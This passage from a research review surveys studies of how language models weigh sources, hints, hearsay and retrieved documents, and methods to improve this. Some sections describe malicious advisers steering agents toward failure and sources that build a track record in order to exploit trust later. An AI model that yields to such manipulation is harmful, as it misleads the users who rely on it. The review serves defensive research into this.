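| 50% | 1.10 | 1.61 | 2.89 |
| 75% | 2.20 | 1.68 | 3.30 |
| 95% | 4.04 | 1.91 | 3.99 |
| 100% | infinity | 2.10 | 4.41 |

A predictor that is right 25% of the time is only guessing, but its prediction multiplied the odds of the model choosing the predicted option by about 15 in Qwen and 5 in Gemma. A predictor that is never right rules out the option it names, but both models became more likely to choose that option. In Qwen, the average share of answers naming it rose from 49% to 79%.

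Some of the errors came from trusting a source too little. For a 95% accurate source, Qwen's shift was almost exactly right, while Gemma's was less than half the right size. Gemma responded to every predictor roughly as it should have responded to one that was about 63% accurate, so it trusted less accurate predictors too much and more accurate ones too little. A test at only one level of accuracy could easily have given either model a good score.

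The models could treat a statement as evidence against an option. When a professor thought the answer was *not* B, the log-odds of B fell by 3.1 in Qwen and 1.5 in Gemma. But the models failed to infer that an answer of "B" from a source that is always wrong is also evidence against B.

Describing the source as a malicious actor trying to mislead the model reduced the shift to about 0.44 in both models, but the shift should have been zero or negative. In another test, the researchers put the professor's or dog's hint in a passage supposedly retrieved from a website and warned the model not to rely on the suggested answer. The warning reduced the shifts by 1.0 to 2.0, but they all stayed positive.

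Guo and colleagues suggest that such habits could come from training that rewards a model for following hints. They tested this on a very small network with two invented sources, one worthless and one right about 47.5% of the time on four-option questions. The network first learned to weigh both sources almost correctly. The researchers then rewarded it equally for choosing either source's answer. Afterwards it still responded more to the better source, but the worthless one now influenced it substantially too. This shows that the explanation is possible, but the researchers could not confirm it for Qwen or Gemma because they did not have those models' training records.

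All three language models had two to four billion parameters, because hundreds of attempts per question would have been too expensive with larger ones.

### Stated reliability in larger models

*When Models Defer to Wrong Answers* (Ravikiran and Vohra, September 2026) reports an audit of larger models, though none is among the best of late 2026. The models answered multiple-choice questions in English and four Indian languages, with extended reasoning turned off. The researchers then added a line saying that some source had chosen a particular wrong option, and counted how often a model that had answered correctly without the line switched to that option.

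| Model | Source right 20% of the time | Right 50% | Right 90% | "A subject expert" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 1.3% | 8.8% | 58.6% | 66.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2.6% | 2.1% | 20.3% | 37.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 7.4% | 7.0% | 9.6% | 17.0% |
| Qwen3-32B | 27.3% | 28.2% | 25.9% | 37.0% |

Gemma and Claude responded strongly to the stated figure, GPT-5.4 barely did, and Qwen ignored it. Across all four models, 41.1% of correct answers changed to a wrong one when an expert had given it, compared with 12.5% when "most people who saw this question" had chosen it.

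A model should often follow a source that is right 90% of the time, so GPT-5.4's lead at 90% in the table shows that it was the least gullible, not necessarily that it responded best. Questions in this benchmark can have up to ten options. If the source's errors are random, then on a ten-option question its choice multiplies the odds of the named option against any other by 0.9 ÷ (0.1/9), or 81. A model should switch unless it initially gave its own answer more than 81 times the probability of the named one. GPT-5.4 answered only 46% of the questions correctly on its own, far less than a 90% source would have, so GPT-5.4's low rate of switching may mean that it changes its answers too rarely.

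For a source that is right 20% of the time, the same calculation gives a factor of only 2.25. A model should therefore rarely switch, so Qwen's 27% rate looks much too high. The other low rates are harder to judge, because the researchers did not report how often a model switched to the same wrong option after an irrelevant sentence.

Ravikiran and Vohra rightly describe their measure as sensitivity to stated reliability rather than calibration. Working out how often each model should switch answers would require knowing its confidence in its original answers, and they collected only one answer per prompt.

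### Hearsay and newer models

In *Hearsay or Fact?*, Jhang (2026) tested newer models in October, including GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash. A model read a short description of a scene and gave the probability that another statement about it was true. In a separate conversation, it also read a sentence that made the statement more or less likely. The prompt introduced this sentence with either "Here is something else you learned" or "Someone said that".

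Jhang tested 15 combinations of model and settings. With the "learned" version, the probabilities moved in the right direction by an average of 16 to 29 percentage points. In 13 of the 15 combinations, they moved 2.0 to 8.9 points less for hearsay. The dataset records only whether each sentence should raise or lower the probability, so Jhang makes no claim about the right size of the discount.

A modest discount could well be correct. Suppose that what people say about a scene is true 85% of the time, and that a false remark would leave the probability unchanged. A sentence that would move a model's probability by 20 points as a known fact should then move it by 17 as hearsay. Some models were also more likely to move in the wrong direction when the sentence was hearsay, which this kind of discounting would not explain.

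### How easily should new evidence overturn a report?

Two readers can give a claim the same probability but need very different amounts of evidence to change their minds. Li, Wu and colleagues (November 2026) studied this with coin tosses in *Same Answer, Different Future*. If an observer with no initial view of a coin has seen k heads in n tosses, the probability of heads on the next toss is (k + 1)/(n + 2). An observer who has seen four heads in eight tosses and another who has seen 32 in 64 should therefore both say 0.50. If each then sees 12 heads in 16 more tosses, the first should move to 17/26, or 0.65, and the second to 45/82, or 0.55.

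The researchers gave nine open models either a list of 64 coin tosses or a summary of how many were heads. They then showed the models new tosses and calculated how many observations the original evidence seemed to be worth. The correct answer is 64 in both cases. The results ranged from 20 to 53 for the list and from 9 to 151 for the summary, depending on the model and the question. The largest models, with up to 397 billion parameters, came no closer to 64 than the smallest.

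Some prompts gave evidence as testimony. They said that a source's earlier reports had been accurate 95% or 55% of the time, and that the source now put the probability of heads at some figure. A sensible reader would discount the figure at the start and abandon it if the tosses contradicted it. Of the six models tested this way, only Qwen3-32B did both. After 16 new tosses, Llama 3.1 8B had not revised the source's figure at all when asked how many heads to expect in the next hundred. When asked the equivalent question, the probability of heads on the next toss, it treated the figure as worth 54 observations.

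The errors largely disappeared when models reasoned before answering. Three of them wrote down the old counts, added the new ones and answered from the total, which gave 64 observations the weight of between 58 and 67. Among the strongest models tested, Gemini 4 Argon and Claude Opus 5.5 also gave both the list and the summary a weight close to 64, while GPT-6 Sol gave the summary only 55% to 73% of the list's weight. Few sources come with a tally that a model can add up, so models would probably do worse with newspapers.

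A model can also change its answer too much by giving too little weight to what it already knew. The updating rule keeps the old log-odds at full weight and adds the new evidence to them. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) found that nine models gave their earlier preference between two answers only 0.20 to 0.65 of its full weight after seeing evidence. At a weight of 0.5, a model that had favoured one of two possible answers by 2 in log-odds, a probability of 0.88, would drop to 0.73 before counting the new evidence. Attributing the evidence to a software tool made the models discount their earlier preference further.

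This seems to conflict with the results of Guo and colleagues, whose models added a constant amount and kept their earlier preferences almost intact. One likely reason is that *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* read probabilities directly from the position where the answer goes, while Guo and colleagues counted final answers after the models had reasoned at length.

### Why do the results differ so much?

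Learn2Discern found almost no response to reliability, the smallest models in the hint experiments responded weakly, and Gemma 4 31B responded strongly. The results differ partly because a model given a number in the prompt doesn't have to recall anything about the source. A gap between 20% and 90% is also easier to respond to than a gap between two news sites that experts rate almost the same.

In all three studies, the model had to weigh a single source against its own view. Schuster's models usually had two outside sources to compare and no view of their own. Models in the SMeL Test made far fewer errors with two sources than with one.

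The measurements also differ in whether they can detect a change in confidence that leaves the model's preferred answer the same. If confidence fell from 0.9 to 0.6, Guo and colleagues would see the drop in their hundreds of samples, but Ravikiran and Vohra would not, and Learn2Discern could miss it.

Size may explain why Gemma 4 31B responded to stated reliability much more than Gemma 4-E2B did. But it can't be the whole explanation, because Qwen3-32B didn't respond to the stated figure, while the much smaller Qwen 3.5-2B responded somewhat. Reasoning may matter more. Ravikiran and Vohra turned it off, and Learn2Discern's basic prompt asked for only a number, so both may underestimate how well the same models could do if they reasoned first. Yet the small Qwen and Gemma models followed the dog even though they reasoned before answering.

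## How can models be taught to weigh sources better in use?

Developers can improve how an already trained model uses sources by changing its prompt, splitting its work into separate steps, or training it further. Changing the prompt adds only a few words to each request. Separate steps require running the model several times per request, and further training usually needs thousands of examples with known answers.

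### Prompts that ask about the source

Ashkinaze and colleagues ran Learn2Discern with the basic prompt and four longer ones. One of the longer prompts told the model to rate the outlet first, then to change its answer a lot for highly reliable sources and very little for unreliable ones.

With this prompt, source discernment was 0.089. In samples that used the basic prompt, GPT-4.1 mini scored 0.029 and GPT-5 mini 0.023. These scores are better baselines than the overall average of 0.03, which seems to combine all five prompts. Rating the source first therefore helped, but the outlet still had little influence. Even a model that followed its own ratings perfectly would often be wrong, because those ratings were only moderately accurate.

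Another prompt described the task as Bayesian updating, with the model's previous answer as its prior belief and the outlet's reliability as the strength of the new evidence. This also raised source discernment, but models changed their answers too much and abandoned correct ones. The wording may be the cause, because the prompt has the model assess the source's reliability but not its own confidence in its first answer, and Bayesian updating requires both.

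Of the other two prompts, one had the model decide whether its original answer was correct and, if so, keep it. This improved correct defence, though a model that never changed its answer would score perfectly on that measure. The other prompt, which called for step-by-step reasoning, improved two measures of how models respond to true and false claims. Ashkinaze and colleagues recommend adding such instructions to search-based systems because they require so few resources.

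### Supplying what the model would otherwise assume

A model may rely on a source's reputation because it lacks the fact it needs. In *Source Preference in the Wild*, Song, Park and colleagues (2026) had 12 models, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Gemini 3.7 Flash, search the web for products, hotels and academic papers. Every model favoured some websites over others that offered equally suitable items.

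This preference often outweighed quality. The researchers examined pairs in which one item met one fewer requirement than the other and the agent chose only one. When the worse item came from a favoured site and the better one from a disfavoured site, agents typically chose the worse item 68% of the time. When the sites were reversed, they chose it 2% of the time.

When a product page gave no price, agents sometimes justified choosing a favoured shop by saying it was usually cheap. Song and colleagues tested three remedies on pairs of products that met the same requirements, one from a favoured shop and one from a disfavoured shop. The table shows how often each model chose the favoured shop's product. An agent with no preference would choose it half the time.

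| Model | No remedy | Same price shown for both | Told that the shop has no relation to price | Told that the other shop is usually cheap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 nano | 69% | 65% | 68% | 52% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 96% | 89% | 97% | 83% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 84% | 66% | 83% | 77% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 96% | 94% | 98% | 74% |
| Tulu 3 8B | 88% | 59% | 88% | 76% |

Showing the price reduced the preference in every model, but only slightly in Qwen3.5-27B. Telling models that the shop was irrelevant had almost no effect. Telling them that the other shop was cheap worked in every model, but this only replaces one untested assumption with another. It also requires the developer to know already which shop the model is biased against. Finding the missing price is a better remedy where the price is available.

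### Checking an answer against each document

In *ConflictScore*, Liu, Halfaker and colleagues (2026) showed models where their retrieved documents disagreed and had them answer again. Their method splits the first answer into separate claims, then has a model label whether each document supports, contradicts or is irrelevant to each claim.

They tested this on TruthfulQA, with ten search results for each question. The accuracy of gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, rose from 82.6% to 85.0%. With a prompt that only encouraged the model to consider the evidence, accuracy was 83.9%. Among the questions where the method found conflicts, the second attempt corrected 25 of the model's 39 wrong answers and changed 7 of its 182 right answers to wrong ones.

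The method treats a conspiracy site and an encyclopedia alike. In one case, a model correctly answered that Singapore bans importing and selling chewing gum but not chewing it, then changed its answer because several authoritative-looking documents said chewing was illegal too. Liu and colleagues tried having gpt-oss-20b assess the documents' trustworthiness before its second attempt, and its accuracy on TruthfulQA rose from 85.03% to 85.19%. The benchmark has about 800 questions, so the gain is roughly one more right answer and could easily be chance.

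Checking every claim against every document is also slow. Liu and colleagues needed about six hours to test conflict detection on 2,293 examples with Claude Haiku 4.5. Prompting alone is faster but was less effective. When GPT-5.4 mini wrote short reports from conflicting documents, 51% of its claims were supported by some documents and contradicted by others. Detailed instructions to hedge and attribute claims reduced this only to 50%. The measure may understate the benefit of these instructions, because it can still count "A reports X" and "B reports Y" as two one-sided claims.

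### Keeping advice away from the decision

The agents in *Under the Influence* could usually tell good advice from bad when asked, but often followed bad advice anyway. Robinson and colleagues therefore built a "vigilance harness", a procedure that queries the model three times at each step, in separate contexts:

- One query reads the adviser's message and identifies the recommended action.
- One rates how well that action serves the goal, from −1 to 1, without seeing the message, so persuasive wording can't affect the rating.
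- One chooses the agent's own next action without any advice.

The procedure also keeps a running estimate, λ, of how useful the adviser is, from 0 to 1. It starts at 0.5. If v is the rating of the latest recommended action, the procedure first calculates the probability that the adviser is helpful:

P = (1 + v)λ / [(1 + v)λ + (1 − v)(1 − λ)]

It then moves λ part of the way towards P, and further when the rating is more extreme:

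new λ = λ + 0.5 × |v| × (P − λ)

When the adviser's action differs from the agent's own, the agent follows the adviser only if λ is greater than τ, an estimate of how often the agent succeeds alone.

Suppose τ is 0.7 and a new adviser recommends an action that the model rates at 0.8. P is then 0.9 and λ rises to 0.66, which is below τ, so the agent ignores the advice. On a task with a single decision, this agent would follow a new adviser over its own choice only if it rated the recommended action above about 0.89. An agent with τ above 0.75 would never follow such advice.

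The researchers compared the procedure with a cheaper remedy, a warning in the prompt that the advice could be helpful or manipulative. Combining the reported changes with the original success rates gives these averages across six 2026 models:

| | Malicious adviser | Helpful adviser |
|---|---|---|
| No remedy | 31% | 91% |
| Warning in the prompt | 49% | 76% |
| Vigilance harness | 67% | 74% |

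With no adviser, the agents succeeded 71% of the time. The harness therefore protected them well from bad advice but removed most of the benefit of good advice, and they would have done about as well by ignoring every adviser. On average, the harness gives better results than no remedy unless more than about two-thirds of advisers are honest.

Robinson and colleagues attribute the lost benefit largely to the agents' high success rates without advice. A weaker agent would have a lower τ and listen more. A deeper limit of the procedure is that the agent trusts an adviser only as far as it can see for itself that the advice is good, while testimony is most valuable when the hearer can't check it. An adviser who knows something the agent doesn't may therefore get a low rating for excellent advice.

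The harness does have the advantage that a user can inspect the ratings and see why the agent accepted or rejected the advice.

### Building trust from a record

A record of past answers lets a model rely on a source it can't check. In *Epistemic Context Learning*, Zhou, Song and colleagues (2026) gave models a question along with answers from several "peer" models. The models also saw the peers' answers to five earlier questions.

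In the first experiments, one peer was always right and the other always wrong. The researchers fine-tuned Qwen 2.5-3B, a small model, with a reward for correct answers. When the peers showed their reasoning, the model reached 86.5% on Math500, a set of mathematics problems. Accuracy fell only to 81.1% when the researchers swapped the peers' roles on the final question, so the model had learned little about whom to trust and was mostly judging the peers' reasoning. When both peers were wrong, accuracy dropped to 48.7%.

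Zhou and colleagues then split the work into two stages. In the first, the model sees only the record and writes a profile of each peer. In the second, it sees the profiles, the new question and the peers' new answers, but not the record. Because the model writes the profiles before it sees the new answers, a persuasive answer can't change them.

They also rewarded the model for naming the reliable peer at the end of the first stage. The table shows Qwen 2.5-3B's accuracy on Math500 after each kind of training:

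| Training | Peers give answers only | Peers show their reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| One stage | 73.0% | 86.5% |
| Two stages | 75.7% | 94.6% |
| Two stages, with a reward for naming the reliable peer | 81.1% | 100% |

Without the separation, the extra reward lowered the one-stage model's accuracy from 73.0% to 62.2% when peers gave only answers, because the model learned to guess the reliable peer from clues in the current question.

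Larger models could use the two stages without further training. In one test on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, one peer was always right and three argued for wrong answers. Gemini 3 Pro scored 90% alone, 90% with the peers' answers but no record, and 100% with the two-stage method. GPT-5.2 scored 87.5%, 92.5% and 97.5% in the same three conditions. The test had only 40 questions, so a ten-point difference is four questions. The gains were smaller when the peers were ordinary models of differing ability, and in one such comparison Gemini 3 Pro's score fell from 90% to 85%.

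A model that trusts a source because of its record can be misled if the source changes. When the researchers swapped the peers' roles for models using the two-stage method, the accuracy of Gemini 3 Flash fell by more than 40%. This confirms that the model was using the record, but it also means that a source could earn trust with a few good answers and then exploit it. Even five right answers out of five don't justify certainty. Laplace's rule of succession, which assumes no initial view of the source's reliability, gives a probability of 6/7, or about 0.86, that the next answer will be right. In the test with three deceptive peers, the reliable one never made a mistake, so trusting it completely did no harm. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge the danger of relying too much on a source that later fails or comes under an attacker's control.

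### Training models to use credibility labels

Training can teach a model to weigh sources without relying on the prompt alone. In an early attempt, *Not All Contexts Are Equal* (Pan, Cao and colleagues, 2024) labelled each retrieved document as having high, medium or low credibility. The models of the time used these labels inconsistently. On news questions with fake articles among the documents, the labels raised ChatGPT's score from 0.231 to 0.408 but lowered Llama 2 70B's from 0.430 to 0.279.

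Pan and colleagues then fine-tuned small models on about 15,000 labelled examples. GPT-3.5 wrote many of the target answers, which explained how the labels and the documents' content supported the conclusion. A fine-tuned Mistral 7B scored 0.613 on the news questions, against 0.315 for the ordinary version given the same labels. The training labels measured a document's relevance to the question, so the model had learned to use credibility labels in general, not just labels for source reliability.

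But in the news test, every fake article had a low credibility label, so a model could do well by following the labels without judging any source itself. It would have followed them just as closely if someone had labelled the fakes as highly credible.

*CrEst* (2025) replaces human labels with an automatic estimate of how well each document agrees with the others in the same search. According to the paper, this can fail when most of the documents are unreliable. Bixonimania would be a hard case. Copied documents would also be a problem because they always agree with each other.

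### Training against repetition

Repeating a claim could reverse the models' usual preference for official sources, and prompts only partly corrected this. Schuster and colleagues also fine-tuned Gemma 3 4B, a small model, to answer as if the claim had not been repeated.

They used two copies of the model. The "teacher" stayed fixed and read two conflicting tables, one from each source. The "student" read the same tables with one of them repeated, and training moved its answer probabilities towards the teacher's. The training objective was:

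loss = 0.2 × (difference from the teacher without repetition) + 0.8 × (difference from the teacher with repetition)

The first term discourages the student from changing its ordinary preferences, and the second penalises it for responding to the repeated table. The researchers trained the student on 1,500 conflicts between newspapers and named people, then tested it on government bodies and social media users, neither of which appeared in training. They also prompted the model to consider its sources' credibility.

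Before training, repetition changed the model's preference by 45.9 percentage points in a test that set a claim from a government body against one with no source. Training reduced this effect by 79.2%, to 9.55 points. The model's preference for the government body fell from 29.6 points to 21.5, so it kept 72.5% of that preference. When the test set the government body against social media users, training reduced the effect of repetition by 78.3% and raised the preference for the government body from 3.4 points to 9.1.

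This is a large improvement for little training, but the student learns its preferences from the teacher, including any bad ones. The student might also learn to ignore real corroboration. The experiment used exact copies, so it can't show whether the student would still give extra weight to independent reports.

### Training away a preference for a shop

Song and colleagues found that ordinary training data can create preferences between sources. They trained three small models to choose between products from invented shops, using direct preference optimisation, which makes the better response in each training pair more likely. When one shop supplied the better product in 80% of 5,000 training pairs, the models later chose that shop's product 70% to 75% of the time, even when both products were equally good. When it supplied the better product in only 20% of the pairs, they chose it 24%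 to 29% of the time.

Balancing the training data could remove an existing preference. Before training, the models chose Amazon over eBay, Etsy or AliExpress in 54% to 63% of comparisons between equally good products. After training on pairs in which Amazon had the better product half the time, they chose it in 50% to 52%.

Whether this is an improvement depends on what the agent can see. If it can see that two products meet the same requirements, the shop's record adds no information about them. But if the page leaves out an important detail, a shop that is usually better deserves some preference. Song and colleagues tested the balanced models only on equally good products, so we don't know whether the models also lost useful knowledge about reliability.

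### The case against a fixed ranking

All this training requires someone to decide what good judgement looks like. Developers set out some of their aims in public documents. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) describes the values and behaviour that Anthropic intends its Claude models to have, and states that it plays a crucial role in their training. Such a document can describe careful judgement in general terms without ranking particular sources. It is evidence of what the developer wants, but only tests can show how the model behaves.

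A developer might instead train a model to trust governments over newspapers and newspapers over individuals. Schuster and colleagues reject any ranking meant for every context. They think trust in institutions is generally good, but point out that lobbyists can capture an institution and that people with little power are sometimes more credible about their own situation than the institutions above them. A model with a fixed ranking would repeat an official error to all its users and discount the individuals who tried to correct it.

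A fixed ranking of sources also rewards forgery, because forgers gain more by using a name when models trust it more. Suppose a civil registry is right 90% of the time on yes-or-no questions. If a claim starts at even odds, the registry's confirmation should raise its probability to 0.90. Now suppose that one in five documents bearing the registry's name is a forgery that gives the wrong answer. The likelihood ratio falls from 9 to about 2.6, and the probability should rise only to 0.72. A model that had learned to trust the name would still assign 0.90.

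Song and colleagues' experiments support part of this worry. They swapped the names and web addresses of favoured and disfavoured sites while leaving the items' titles and content unchanged. In shopping, models were 19 to 65 percentage points more likely to choose the same product when it carried a favoured site's name and address. In a second, more reassuring experiment, the researchers hid all signs of the source and then restored them. The web address alone accounted for over 80% of the change in nine of eleven models. An address is harder to forge than a name in the text because a search system can record it directly, although a lookalike address might still fool a model.

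Models need to rank sources, because a model that gave a civil registry no more weight than a stranger on social media would be easier to mislead. But a ranking causes problems if it doesn't change with the subject or with what a source has done since it was ranked.

### Can models learn to investigate instead?

A better aim may be to teach models to find out where a document came from and how often its source has been right, as fact-checkers do when they leave a page to look up its publisher. Several experiments are relevant, although none had a model investigate an unfamiliar publisher.

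Zhou and colleagues provide the best support. The larger models identified the reliable peer more than 85% of the time from a short record, and small models learned to do so with training. This suggests that models could use a track record if they had one. On the web, they would first have to find it, and few sites list past claims that a model can check. Song and colleagues' price experiment also offers some support, because agents relied less on a shop's reputation once they had the relevant fact. But finding the fact isn't always enough, since Qwen3.5-27B still chose the favoured shop 94% of the time.

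Investigation can't fully replace trust. A model that checks a website by searching for information about it must believe some of what other pages report, and a forger can plant those pages too. The model therefore needs an initial view of which sources are reliable, and must be willing to revise it. Searching also takes time, which is easier to justify for medical advice than for the colour of someone's shirt.

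Training for this would need cases where the obvious clue is wrong, such as a forged government page or an official figure that an unknown researcher has correctly challenged. It would also need many cases where the official source is right, or the model might learn to distrust institutions. Zhou and colleagues' swap of the two peers could test the trained model if it were run for several rounds. A model with good judgement would probably be fooled the first time a trusted source failed, but should trust that source less after each further error it could confirm.
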